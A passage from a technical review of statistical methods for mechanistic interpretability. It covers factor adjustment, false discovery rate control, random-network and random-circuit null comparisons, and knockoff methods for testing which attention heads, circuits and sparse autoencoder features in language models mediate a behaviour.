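Saha Roy did not use factor adjustment, so we can only infer its effect on the 591 heads. If a researcher had run FarmTest on a table of the null effects, with one row per text and one column per head, the result would depend on why the column averages differ from zero.

Each head's generic effect may be about the same in every text. The adjustment removes shared variation, so it would leave a constant effect in place and remove only noise, which would lengthen the list of reported heads. With 591 of 1,600 heads reported at 5%, the p-value cut-off is about 0.018, or a z-score of about 2.4. A head with a z-score of 2.0 is now left out, but would join the list if the adjustment removed an unrelated factor that accounts for half of its variance.

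Alternatively, the generic effects may vary together across texts. If the letter logits are more spread out in some texts, many sharpening heads could have larger effects in those texts. The strength of this shared effect would not average zero, so FarmTest could subtract most of it and drop many of the 591 heads. That would be desirable at null positions, but at real decisions the same subtraction could remove the effects of heads that carry the decision.

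The third possibility is that the true averages are zero and a shared factor happened to be far from zero in these 100 texts. Factor adjustment is designed to correct this error. The nearly equal numbers of positive and negative heads don't rule it out, because loadings can have either sign. A new set of records would help distinguish it from the others, since real generic effects, unlike a chance pattern, should reappear with the same signs.

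The consistent effects that Saha Roy describes fit the first two explanations better than the third. Hundreds of real effects would also be far more than FarmTest's theory allows, since √1,600 is only 40. So factor adjustment would probably have changed the list without emptying it.

A researcher could combine the two corrections by subtracting each head's effect at null positions from its effect at a decision in the same text, then filling the table with these differences. FarmTest would then test the more relevant hypothesis while removing shared sampling errors. Sharpening heads would still be a problem unless the target at the null positions was also the letter the model ranks as most likely.

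### Comparing heads with other heads

Huang compared selected attention heads in GPT-2 small with randomly chosen ones. In the task, a sequence of four common words repeats, and the model has to produce the fourth word after the first three appear again. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads on 100 examples and selected the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word. Huang used the other 100 examples only for testing.

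On the held-out examples, ablating one of the five selected heads reduced the log-probability by 0.412 on average. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, for which the average reduction was 0.029. Another 1,000 sets had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, and their average was 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412, so p = 0.001 in both comparisons.

This shows that the five heads matter more than most heads, but they could be important for any task. Huang also ablated them on simple addition problems and subtracted the effect there from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, which implies an effect of about 0.27 on arithmetic, or two thirds of the effect on copying. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011 but varied widely, and the p-value was 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance,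 the difference was only 0.056 and the p-value was 0.274.

When each head is tested against an effect of zero, adding prompts eventually makes almost every head significant. That did not happen here, because each head was compared with the spread between heads, and measuring the heads more precisely doesn't make them more alike.

The evidence against specificity is limited, though. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, and the average log-probability of the correct answer was −7.44, compared with −0.83 for copying, so it isn't clear that a given change in log-probability means the same thing at both levels. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the selected heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

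A single random set of heads is a poor control. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) showed this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* for a model that answers questions about images. They selected heads by how strongly the heads attended to the relevant part of an image, using 12 variants of this score. They then forced the selected heads to attend to either the correct part or a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. On this measure, individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84. No selected set was significantly better than its random counterparts, but comparing it with a single low-scoring random set could have made it look much better.

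But when Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads' attention to the image altogether, two of the selected sets had effects 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 matched random sets. These two scored about 0.125, while sets chosen to do general damage, such as whole layers or 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025.

Matched comparisons work better for testing sets of heads than for testing many heads individually. If a layer has 40 heads and a researcher ranks each head against the other 39, the smallest possible p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. In a search over 1,600 heads at an FDR of 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can select a head with that p-value only if it selects at least 800 heads in total. Pooling heads from different layers allows smaller p-values, but the heads are then no longer matched by layer.

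### Tests of whole circuits

Formal tests against random alternatives entered circuit research with Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They started with three strict requirements for a circuit, which they treated as a set of connections, or edges, between components:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
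- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** no edge should be unnecessary. The test compares the effect of removing an edge with the effect of removing one from a random path added to the circuit, and applies a Bonferroni correction across edges.

The equivalence test allows the share of prompts to lie between 40% and 60%, so a circuit does not fail over a trivial difference just because the sample is large. A similar tolerance would help in a search for mediators. The researcher would test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size, but would have to justify that minimum.

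Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, the one for repeating sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing program documentation passed only minimality. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small and the circuit for choosing a later year failed all three. Passing equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the requirement, and a test with too little power may fail to reject it even when it is false. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

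They also compared the discovered circuits with random ones, which is an easier test to pass. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was no longer true of the documentation circuit. They concluded that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

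Comparison with random circuits has since become a common check. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports that its circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour better than random sets of edges did, by 86 to 94 percentage points in four models. But random edges are an easy baseline to beat, because a circuit that every task needs would also beat them.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set with the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks. But removing another task's circuit lowered it nearly as much. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits with one discovery method, and by 5.4 points more with a second.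 The circuits for different tasks largely contained the same MLP blocks.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

There may not be a single correct list to recover. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but this may not mean that the mechanisms differ, since edges found only for rare words also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches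 with equally common words also returned different edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the search picks one of many equally valid circuits. The pipeline can detect real differences, as it did in six small models trained to follow two different rules. If they are right, an edge may belong to one valid circuit and be missing from another, and it is unclear whether reporting that edge counts as a false discovery.

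### Random networks as a null

The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple testing found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean any explanation that an analysis produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

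To detect such results in a neural network, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1)

so 20 random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

The paper's appendix applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but none beat probes trained on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those trained on the random copies only in the middle layers. Words carry much of this information before the network processes them, and some of it remains after random layers process them.

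The third test concerned the locations of places named in the text. The researchers kept the learned embeddings of Pythia-160m, the vectors that represent its input tokens, and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and the activations after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, but this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over guessing.

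A search for mediators would probably find spurious ones in a random network as well. In an untrained transformer, changing "nurse" to "man" still changes the input to many heads, and their outputs still reach the logits. The same word change passes through the same random weights on every prompt, so a head's tiny effect on the logit difference may well have a consistent sign. With enough prompts, a test of zero effect would then detect it. Factor adjustment would probably not remove the effect if it is nearly constant across prompts. Comparing effect sizes with those in an untrained model might be too lenient, because the untrained model's outputs respond so weakly that almost any trained component would have a larger effect.

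Networks trained for something else can provide a harder comparison. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks that solve differential equations, and counts a finding only if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. Shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time was useless as a null. It destroys the smoothness that even random networks preserve, so every concept passed easily.

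Nulls for a single direction in a network also differ in what they test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses random directions with the same covariance as the activations to test whether any typical direction would move the output. It also refits the direction after shuffling the labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides failures into four kinds. The last column gives what the methods' assumptions imply for factor adjustment, which the paper does not discuss:

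| Failure | Meaning | Does factor adjustment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Results vary with the data, random seed or settings, or the researcher omitted a correction for multiple testing | Partly |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | No |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | No |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measured quantity is not the one in the claim | No, and it can add to the problem |

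Factor adjustment accounts only for estimation errors that many components share in one sample of prompts. It does not account for how results would vary with a different ablation method or training run. It can also be misspecified if the table does not follow a factor model.

The networks of readers and writers with identical covariances are non-identifiable, meaning that more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart. The paper gives a smaller example with two interchangeable nodes, where a circuit reproduces the output perfectly whether it includes one node or both. Intervening on each node in turn shows that both belong in the circuit. In a large network, the researcher usually doesn't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

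Reporting the 591 heads in Saha Roy's data as heads that choose diagnosis codes would be a mismatch. The paper similarly warns that a component's large indirect effect does not show that the mechanism is located in that component, even though the effect is well defined once the researcher has fixed the intervention. Factor adjustment adds another mismatch if the shared effect has a nonzero average and the researcher reports a component's departure from the shared pattern as its whole effect.

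## Estimating and checking the factor model

Every version of factor adjustment subtracts some number K of latent factors and assumes that what remains is at most weakly correlated. The analyst must estimate K from the table. In a network, the analyst can also test this assumption, which is much harder to do with patients or stocks.

### Choosing the number of factors

The evidence for K lies in the eigenvalues of the table's covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction, and a pervasive factor makes one of them much larger than the rest. The ratio rule that Shi and colleagues use sets K, up to a preset limit, where one eigenvalue exceeds the next by the largest ratio. Here it is for two invented spectra:

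| Eigenvalues | 1st/2nd | 2nd/3rd | 3rd/4th | 4th/5th | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 22, 15, 1.4, 1.3 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 10.71 | 1.08 | 3 |
| 40, 28, 21, 17, 14 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1 |

The top spectrum drops sharply after the third eigenvalue, so there is little doubt that K is 3. In the smooth spectrum below it, the largest ratio is only slightly larger than the others. The rule still returns 1, and its output doesn't show that the choice was close. Subtracting one factor leaves directions with variances of 28, 21, 17 and 14 in the table. The rule never returns zero, because the first ratio it considers corresponds to one factor.

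Bai and Ng's information criteria (2002) add a penalty for each factor. One version chooses the K that minimises

log V(K) + K × log(m)/m

where V(K) is the average squared remainder after subtracting K factors, and m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. With 300 prompts and 1,000 heads, the penalty is 0.019 per factor, so a further factor has to explain about 1.9% of the remaining variance. A factor that explains 1% of every head's variance will usually fail this test, although its eigenvalue in the true correlation matrix is about 11 and the others are about 1.

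Fan, Guo and Zheng (2019), in *Estimating Number of Factors by Adjusted Eigenvalues Thresholding*, use a threshold instead. They work with the correlation matrix, which puts all columns on the same scale. If the columns were independent, every true eigenvalue would be 1, but the largest eigenvalue in a sample of 300 rows and 1,000 columns would be about 8 by chance. They correct each sample eigenvalue for this bias and count those above 1 + √(p/(n − 1)), which is 2.83 here, so the count can be zero. They also prove that no method based on the sample eigenvalues can reliably count factors weaker than roughly this threshold.

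In their simulations with 300 rows, 1,000 columns, normal data and five factors, adjusted thresholds found the right number of factors in 89% to 99.5% of runs, depending on the design. The ratio rule was right in 92% to 100% of runs in three designs but never in the fourth, where it found 1.3 factors on average. The information criterion above almost never found all five. Fewer columns made the task easier in the fourth design and harder in the other three. In one of those three, the ratio rule was right in 26% of runs with 500 columns, and adjusted thresholds were right in 71%.

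Fan, Guo and Zheng also show that a single column with an unusual noise variance can make the ratio rule count a factor that does not exist. Some heads in a network have much larger outputs than others, and because Shi and colleagues apply the rule to the covariance matrix, such a head could count as a factor. Dividing each column by its standard deviation first avoids this.

### Too few factors, too many factors and weak factors

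A factor the analyst fails to subtract keeps the tests correlated. Suppose two factors each account for a quarter of the variance of every idle column, and the analyst removes only one. The other then accounts for a third of the remaining variance. If that factor's average in a study is two standard errors from zero, about 50 of 1,000 idle components pass a cut-off of 2.5, instead of the expected 12.

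Subtracting too many factors can remove real effects. In the extreme case, an extra factor loads on only one column. FarmTest's regression can then fit the factor's average to match that column's mean exactly, so subtracting the factor removes the column's entire effect. A mediator with very variable effects could disappear from the list this way.

Weak factors, which affect only some components, are harder to handle. With 300 prompts and 1,000 heads, the limit of 2.83 corresponds to a factor that accounts for half the variance of each of about five heads. Dozens of small groups of heads could therefore pass adjusted thresholds and be treated as factors. According to Kluger and Owen's results, such local correlations do little harm to the false discovery proportion. Subtracting the factors is riskier, because only a few columns determine each factor's average. If three of the five heads in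 a group are mediators, the regression may attribute their effects to the factor.

Fan and Liao (2019), in *Learning Latent Factors from Diversified Projections*, describe a factor's strength by an exponent α, where the factor's eigenvalue grows in proportion to p^α and p is the number of columns. A pervasive factor has an α of 1. The ratio rule requires many more rows than p^(1 − α). For 10,000 columns, p^(1 − α) is 100 if α is 0.5 and about 1,600 if α is 0.2.

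### Averages with weights fixed in advance

Fan and Liao propose a method that still works if the analyst overestimates the number of factors. Instead of computing eigenvectors, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose R sets of weights, one weight per column in each set, without using the noise in the rows under analysis.
2. For each row, compute the R weighted averages of the columns. These are the estimated factors.
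3. Regress each column on the estimated factors. The intercept is the column's adjusted mean.
4. Divide each adjusted mean by its standard error and apply an ordinary procedure for controlling the FDR.

The averages keep the shared variation and cancel most of the idiosyncratic parts. If there are 1,000 independent idiosyncratic parts, each with variance 1, and the weights are 1 or −1, the error in each average has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

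If there are r real factors, the method is valid for any fixed R that is at least r, because the extra averages add no systematic variation of their own. Fan and Liao present this result for multiple testing as a consequence of their theory, without a separate theorem. For a related regression problem, they prove that the method remains valid even if there are no factors at all. In their simulations of that problem, with 200 rows and 200 columns, subtracting one or more factors did no visible harm when there were no real ones, but subtracting none caused severe bias when there were two.

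The weights must be bounded, the sets of weights must not nearly duplicate one another, and no factor may cancel out in the weighted averages. For example, if half of the heads have a loading of 1 on a factor and the other half have −1, the factor cancels out of a plain average of all heads. For time series, Fan and Liao suggest using loadings estimated from an earlier period as weights. A researcher studying a network could instead estimate the loadings on separate prompts.

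The remaining variation must also be only weakly correlated. Each average includes the true effects of the columns, so most of those effects must be zero or cancel out. If 20 of 1,000 heads have an effect of 0.5, they shift a plain average by 0.01, which is small compared with the sampling error of about 0.06 for a factor of variance 1 and 300 prompts. If 500 heads have that effect, the shift is 0.25.

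Setting R high therefore protects against slightly underestimating the number of factors, but it does not help if there is no fixed number.

### The spectra of language model activations

Published measurements suggest that activations have a few dominant directions, after which the variance declines gradually across many others. Only the dominant directions fit the factor model well.

*Spectral Lens* (2026) describes the eigenvalues of hidden states by a power law, with the j-th eigenvalue proportional to j^(−α). It places the boundary between the leading eigenvalues and the tail at a higher rank in larger models. For example, with 1,000 columns and α = 1, the first direction holds 13% of the variance and the first ten hold 39%, but it takes 24 to reach half. The ratio rule would return one factor, while 47 eigenvalues exceed the adjusted threshold for 300 prompts. Neither number describes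 the spectrum well, because the spectrum has no gap.

The share of variance in the dominant directions varies widely between models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate of the hidden state holds about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together hold about 19% (4% to 31%). *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) finds that a few principal directions are more dominant in transformers than in state-space models. In a model that combines the two architectures, the attention layers increased the first direction's share.

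Some common summaries of a spectrum, such as effective rank, cannot show whether a factor model fits. Effective rank is high when variation is spread evenly over many directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports that, after excluding extreme activations, it is about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Even a value of 90% is compatible with a few strong factors. If three equally strong factors account for half the variance of 4,096 columns and the rest is independent noise, the effective rank is still about 93%.

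Stable rank has the opposite weakness. It is the total squared size of the activations divided by the part along the largest direction, so one dominant direction is enough to make it low. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds a low stable rank in all attention layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but this doesn't show that variation along the other directions is weak.

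The factor model also assumes that each column has the same loadings on every prompt. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides the activation space into regions and fits a separate small factor model to each. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, uses a version with 9,000 regions. If loadings differ that much across ordinary text, one set of loadings will not describe a varied collection of prompts, but it may still describe the narrow set used in a typical search.

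A sparse autoencoder's features differ widely in scale. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature's mean squared activation falls by a factor of roughly 11 to 19 for every tenfold increase in rank across the middle of the range. Without rescaling, the leading eigenvectors would mostly reflect the few most active features. The eigenvalues of the decoder, which holds the features' directions, also follow a power law without a clear gap.

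Features that are active on a large share of tokens are natural candidates for pervasive factors. When Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions that such features represent and retrained the autoencoder, fewer dense features appeared. This suggests that dense features come from the model and not from the autoencoder's training. Some track position in the text, some regulate how spread out the predictions are, and others promote words with particular letters. A researcher might want to subtract position, but a signal for a particular letter could be the mechanism that chooses the first letter of a diagnosis code. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that outlier dimensions, the coordinates with extreme values, favour frequent tokens, so subtracting them could hide part of how a model chooses between a common word and a rare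 one.

Factor adjustment would probably remove the largest shared variation in a table of activations but leave more correlation than the theorems allow. This inference rests on measurements from general text, whereas a search for mediators uses similar prompts and often one number per head, so its activation table could have a simpler spectrum. Low-dimensional activations are possible: in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a small four-layer transformer typically used far fewer dimensions than it had. None of these measurements was made on an effect table.

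### Running the procedure where no mediator exists

A researcher can test the whole procedure on tables where any component it reports is a false discovery. To make such a table from an effect table, the researcher subtracts each column's mean, then multiplies each row by 1 or −1 at random. This removes the average effects but preserves the correlations between heads. One effect table yields thousands of such trials without another run of the model. If prompts share templates, all rows from one template should get the same sign.

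When every report is false, the FDR is the probability of reporting anything. At a target of 10%, the procedure should report something in no more than about 10% of trials. With 1,000 trials, a rate above 12% would be evidence that the procedure exceeds its target. The length of the lists also matters, because an occasional list of 200 heads would show that the adjustment has not removed the bursts of false reports.

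A method can pass this test and still make errors when a shared effect has a non-zero average or when the effects are skewed. The random signs give every factor a true average of zero and make every column symmetric, so the trials never include these cases.

For an activation table, the researcher can shuffle the exposure labels among the prompts. No head then has a first link, but some heads still affect the output. Shi and colleagues' simulations left out this case. In the earlier example, 320 of the 1,000 heads affect the output. If the tests always detect those 320 links, FADMT's cut-off at a target of 10% would settle at about 0.034, and the method would report about 12 heads, all of them false positives.

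Saha Roy's comparison of one half of the null positions with the other was a check of this kind, but without factor adjustment.

### Planted mediators and known circuits

To measure power as well, the researcher can add a known effect to some columns of the table with random signs. Suppose 20 heads receive an effect and the procedure reports 22, including 16 of the 20. Power is then 80%, and the false discovery proportion is 6/22, or 27%. Repeating this with new signs shows how often the proportion far exceeds its average.

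Planting effects in heads with high loadings is a harder test than planting them in randomly chosen heads, because the regression can mistake those effects for the factor. If the procedure finds most of the randomly chosen heads but misses those with high loadings, the researcher should not trust it to find mediators that share a direction.

Planted numbers can test the statistics, but they don't reproduce how an early component in a network can change later ones. Testing that requires a model with a known circuit. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into a transformer that carries it out. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers to follow a known circuit while preventing the other components from affecting the output. They used these models to evaluate existing methods for finding circuits.

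Such models would test the two routes differently. In the effect table, columns outside the circuit should be close to zero, so any shared variation comes from the mediators. FarmTest could then subtract the effects it is meant to find. In the activation table, idle components may still be correlated with the circuit, so a regression could mistakenly report them as mediators.

Good results on these models would be weaker evidence than bad results. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings from Tracr's models may not apply to normally trained models. Models like Gupta and colleagues' also lack most of the generic effects that made hundreds of heads significant in Saha Roy's study.

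### Changing the number of factors and the prompts

If a few factors explain the shared variation, the results should change little once K, the number of factors, is large enough. The researcher can check this by running the procedure with K from 0 to 20, for example, and comparing the lists of selected components. A list that keeps changing suggests a smooth spectrum. A stable list does not prove that the adjustment worked, because every run may subtract the same real effect.

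The researcher can check the model more directly by examining what remains after subtracting K factors. For a table of 300 prompts and 1,000 heads, the researcher standardises the columns of the remainder and computes the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. Shuffling each column separately and recomputing the eigenvalue gives the value expected by chance, about 8 for a table of this size. An eigenvalue of 20 after subtracting ten factors would contradict the assumption that the remaining correlations are weak.

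A real factor should also have similar loadings when the researcher estimates them on two separate halves of the prompts. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 loadings typically have a correlation of only about 0.03 in absolute value. When several eigenvalues are close together, their factors can mix, so the researcher should check whether the loadings from one half are linear combinations of those from the other.

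A researcher can also use new prompts to find which reported heads were false discoveries. If the procedure reports 40 heads, patching each on 10,000 further prompts takes 400,000 reruns. If a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across independent prompts, these reruns measure its average effect to within about 0.004. The researcher can then estimate the false discovery proportion in an ordinary model as the share of the 40 heads whose average effect is smaller than a minimum set in advance.

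Méloux and colleagues resampled prompts to address a similar question for a circuit-finding method, but they tested the stability of the circuits rather than of latent factors.

### Intervening on the factors

A factor model can pass all the statistical checks and still lead the researcher to subtract a mediator. To test whether the factor mediates the behaviour, the researcher can alter it directly. For an activation table, the researcher computes how much the factor differs between two matched prompts, then reruns one prompt, shifting every head's recorded value by its loading times that difference and leaving the idiosyncratic parts unchanged. Repeating the shift with random sets of loadings of the same overall size provides a comparison.

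If the shift reproduces much of the exposure's effect on the output, and the random sets do not, the factor mediates the behaviour. The factor model may describe the activations well, but subtracting the factor would remove the effect under study. The next step is to find the heads that write the factor. Tigges and colleagues ran interventions of this kind on the sentiment direction, although they did not choose the direction by factor adjustment.

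A factor in an effect table is a pattern of effects, so the researcher cannot test it by altering an activation. They can instead compare the factor's value on each prompt with properties of the prompt, such as the size of the logit difference before patching. If the factor's value rises and falls with the logit difference, the factor should be much weaker on a new set of prompts with nearly equal logit differences. If it is just as strong on those prompts, the researcher has not yet identified what the adjustment is subtracting.

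## Knockoffs, stability filters and other ways to limit spurious components

Factor adjustment changes the test statistics, so a wrong factor model can remove a mediator. Several other methods limit spurious components without subtracting anything. The simplest is to require stronger evidence for every component. Knockoffs compare each component with an artificial copy, and stability filters keep only the components that reappear when the prompts change.

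### The price of allowing for any dependence

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction divides the q of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m to cover the worst-case dependence between p-values. An idle component's p-value lies between (k − 1) × q/m and k × q/m with probability q/m. The procedure can then report the component only in a list of at least k, where one false report adds at most 1/k to the false discovery proportion. Over all k from 1 to m, each idle component therefore adds at most (q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) to the FDR. There are at most m idle components, so the FDR is at most q times the sum, whatever the dependence. Dividing q by the sum in advance lowers this bound to q.

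The sum grows slowly, from about 7.5 for 1,000 tests to 11.4 for 50,000. If the procedure reports 20 of 1,000 components at q = 5%, the correction lowers the p-value cut-off from 0.001 to 0.00013, which raises the z-score a component needs from 3.29 to 3.82. Using about 35% more prompts would offset this increase.

The theorem covers only the average over studies, but the stricter level also makes bursts of false reports rarer. In the earlier example with 900 idle components, 100 real effects and q = 10%, the approximate results are:

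| Value of W | Benjamini-Hochberg: reported (false) | Benjamini-Yekutieli: reported (false) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 (6) | 8 (0) |
| 2 | 366 (267) | 76 (8) |
| 3 | 873 (773) | 303 (205) |

At W = 2, the correction lowers the false discovery proportion from 73% to about 11%. When W exceeds 3, which happens in only about one study in 740, two thirds of the reports are still false. But at W = 1, a much more typical value, the correction drops nearly all the real effects.

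### A contest between each component and its copy

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015. Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, describe a later version, model-X knockoffs, in three steps. For an activation table they are:

1. Generate an artificial copy of every column without using the output. Swapping any set of columns with their copies must leave the joint distribution of the whole table unchanged. The copy of head 7, for example, has the same correlation with head 12 as head 7 itself has.
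2. Fit a model that predicts the output from the originals and copies together. Let Wⱼ be the importance of original j minus the importance of its copy. The original wins if Wⱼ is positive and loses if it is negative.
3. Report every component with Wⱼ ≥ T, where T is the smallest t > 0 for which

(1 + number of components with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of components with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

The null hypothesis is that a component adds nothing to the prediction once the model has all the other components. If that is true, the original and its copy are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to win. The researcher can therefore use the number of losses to estimate the number of false wins.

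Suppose q is 20%. Six originals win by 1.6 or more, one loses by 1.2, four win by between 0.6 and 1.1, and one loses by 0.5:

| t | Wins of at least t | Losses of at least t | (1 + losses)/wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6 | 0 | 17% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 30% |

T is 0.6, and the procedure reports ten components.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the procedure selects either no components or at least 1/q of them, which is ten at q = 10%. If only five components mediate a behaviour, the list will usually be empty, however strong their effects are.

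If the analyst knows the distribution of the activations, the FDR is at most q for any sample size and any relationship between activations and output. Shared factors don't cause the bursts of false reports seen with Benjamini-Hochberg, because swapping any set of idle components with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Each idle component is therefore equally likely to win or lose against its copy, independently of the others, even if the components are highly correlated. In 100 such contests with a margin of at least T, the originals win about 50, give or take five.

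### What a shared factor does to the copies

Shared factors instead reduce power, because they make the copies hard to distinguish from the originals. When the activations are normally distributed and every column has variance 1, the analyst can choose the correlation, 1 − s, between each original and its copy. If s is the same for all columns, it cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. When every pair of columns has a correlation of ρ, that eigenvalue is 1 − ρ, so the correlation between original and copy is at least 2ρ − 1. This minimum is 0.6 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.9 for ρ = 0.95.

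A single pair of near-duplicates can have the same effect. If two heads have a correlation of 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.01, so every copy in the table has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. Letting s differ between columns largely confines the damage to that pair.

Power can disappear at ρ = 0.5 even though each copy is then uncorrelated with its own original, which is what the standard construction aims for. Spector and Janson show that with this construction and ρ of at least 0.5, the sum of an original and its copy on any given prompt is the same for every component. Head 1 minus head 2 therefore equals copy 2 minus copy 1. If the output rises with head 1 and falls equally with head 2, a model that uses the copies fits just as well as the correct one. They prove that when effects are as likely to be negative as positive, power falls to zero as the table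 grows, for nearly every measure of importance.

To fix this, they generate copies that make each original column hard to reconstruct from the rest of the table. In their simulations with correlated columns, these copies often gave far more power and never much less.

The analyst also has to estimate the covariance matrix. With 300 prompts and 1,000 heads, the sample covariance matrix has eigenvalues of zero, so s is zero and every copy is identical to its original. With 2,000 prompts and uncorrelated heads, the smallest sample eigenvalue is only about 0.09, so the copies have a correlation of about 0.83 with their originals. A factor model could give a better estimate. The analyst would use it to build the copies, so an error in it would not directly subtract a mediator's effect.

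### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar studied a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative by people. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, generated Gaussian knockoff copies of them, and predicted the labels from both with penalised logistic regression. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features beat their copies by at least the threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 copies beat their features by that much.

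Enkhbayar chose the 512 features without using the labels, so this screening does not cause the selection bias that may affect the breast cancer study. But the regression omits the other 32,256 features, and a feature may be selected only because it correlates with one of them.

The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. Its own counts suggest a higher share. In its results, 332 features scored higher than their knockoff copies and 180 did not. Features that carry no information about sentiment should score higher than their copies about as often as they score lower, so they account for at most about 180 of the 332. That leaves at least about 150 features that do carry information about sentiment, or about 30% of the total.

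The paper also reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.4, well above the 2 to 3 it describes as meaningful. The ratio is the average Wⱼ of the selected features divided by the average |Wⱼ| of the rest. Selecting the features with the largest Wⱼ guarantees a high ratio, and even the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.

A more serious concern is that the copies assume normally distributed activations. A sparse autoencoder's features are usually zero and never negative. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the sentences, while its Gaussian copy would be non-zero on nearly all of them and often negative. Spector and Janson cite theory and simulations in which knockoffs were fairly robust to a wrong distribution, but here the error could consistently favour the originals. Suppose the label depends on whether feature B exceeds some level, and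 feature A is active only above that level. A adds no information about the label once B is known, but a regression that is linear in B still predicts better with A. The Gaussian copy reproduces only the linear relationship between A and B, so it improves the prediction less, and A would beat its copy much more than half the time.

Even a correct selection shows only that a feature helps to predict the label people gave. The network may not use that feature, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance. Predicting the model's logit difference instead of the label would not solve this problem. In the toy network of ten readers, only the average of all ten equals the direction that drives the output, so each reader improves the prediction even when the other nine are known. All ten therefore count as true discoveries under the knockoff definition, although none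 of them is a mediator.

### Knockoffs for both links of mediation

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free High Dimensional Mediator Selection with False Discovery Rate Control*, compare each component with a generated copy of it, once for each link. For the link from exposure to component, they generate each copy separately and predict the exposure from the component and its copy. For the link from component to outcome, they generate copies of all the components jointly, given the exposure. They then predict the outcome from the exposure, the components and the copies, using a method such as the lasso or a random forest.

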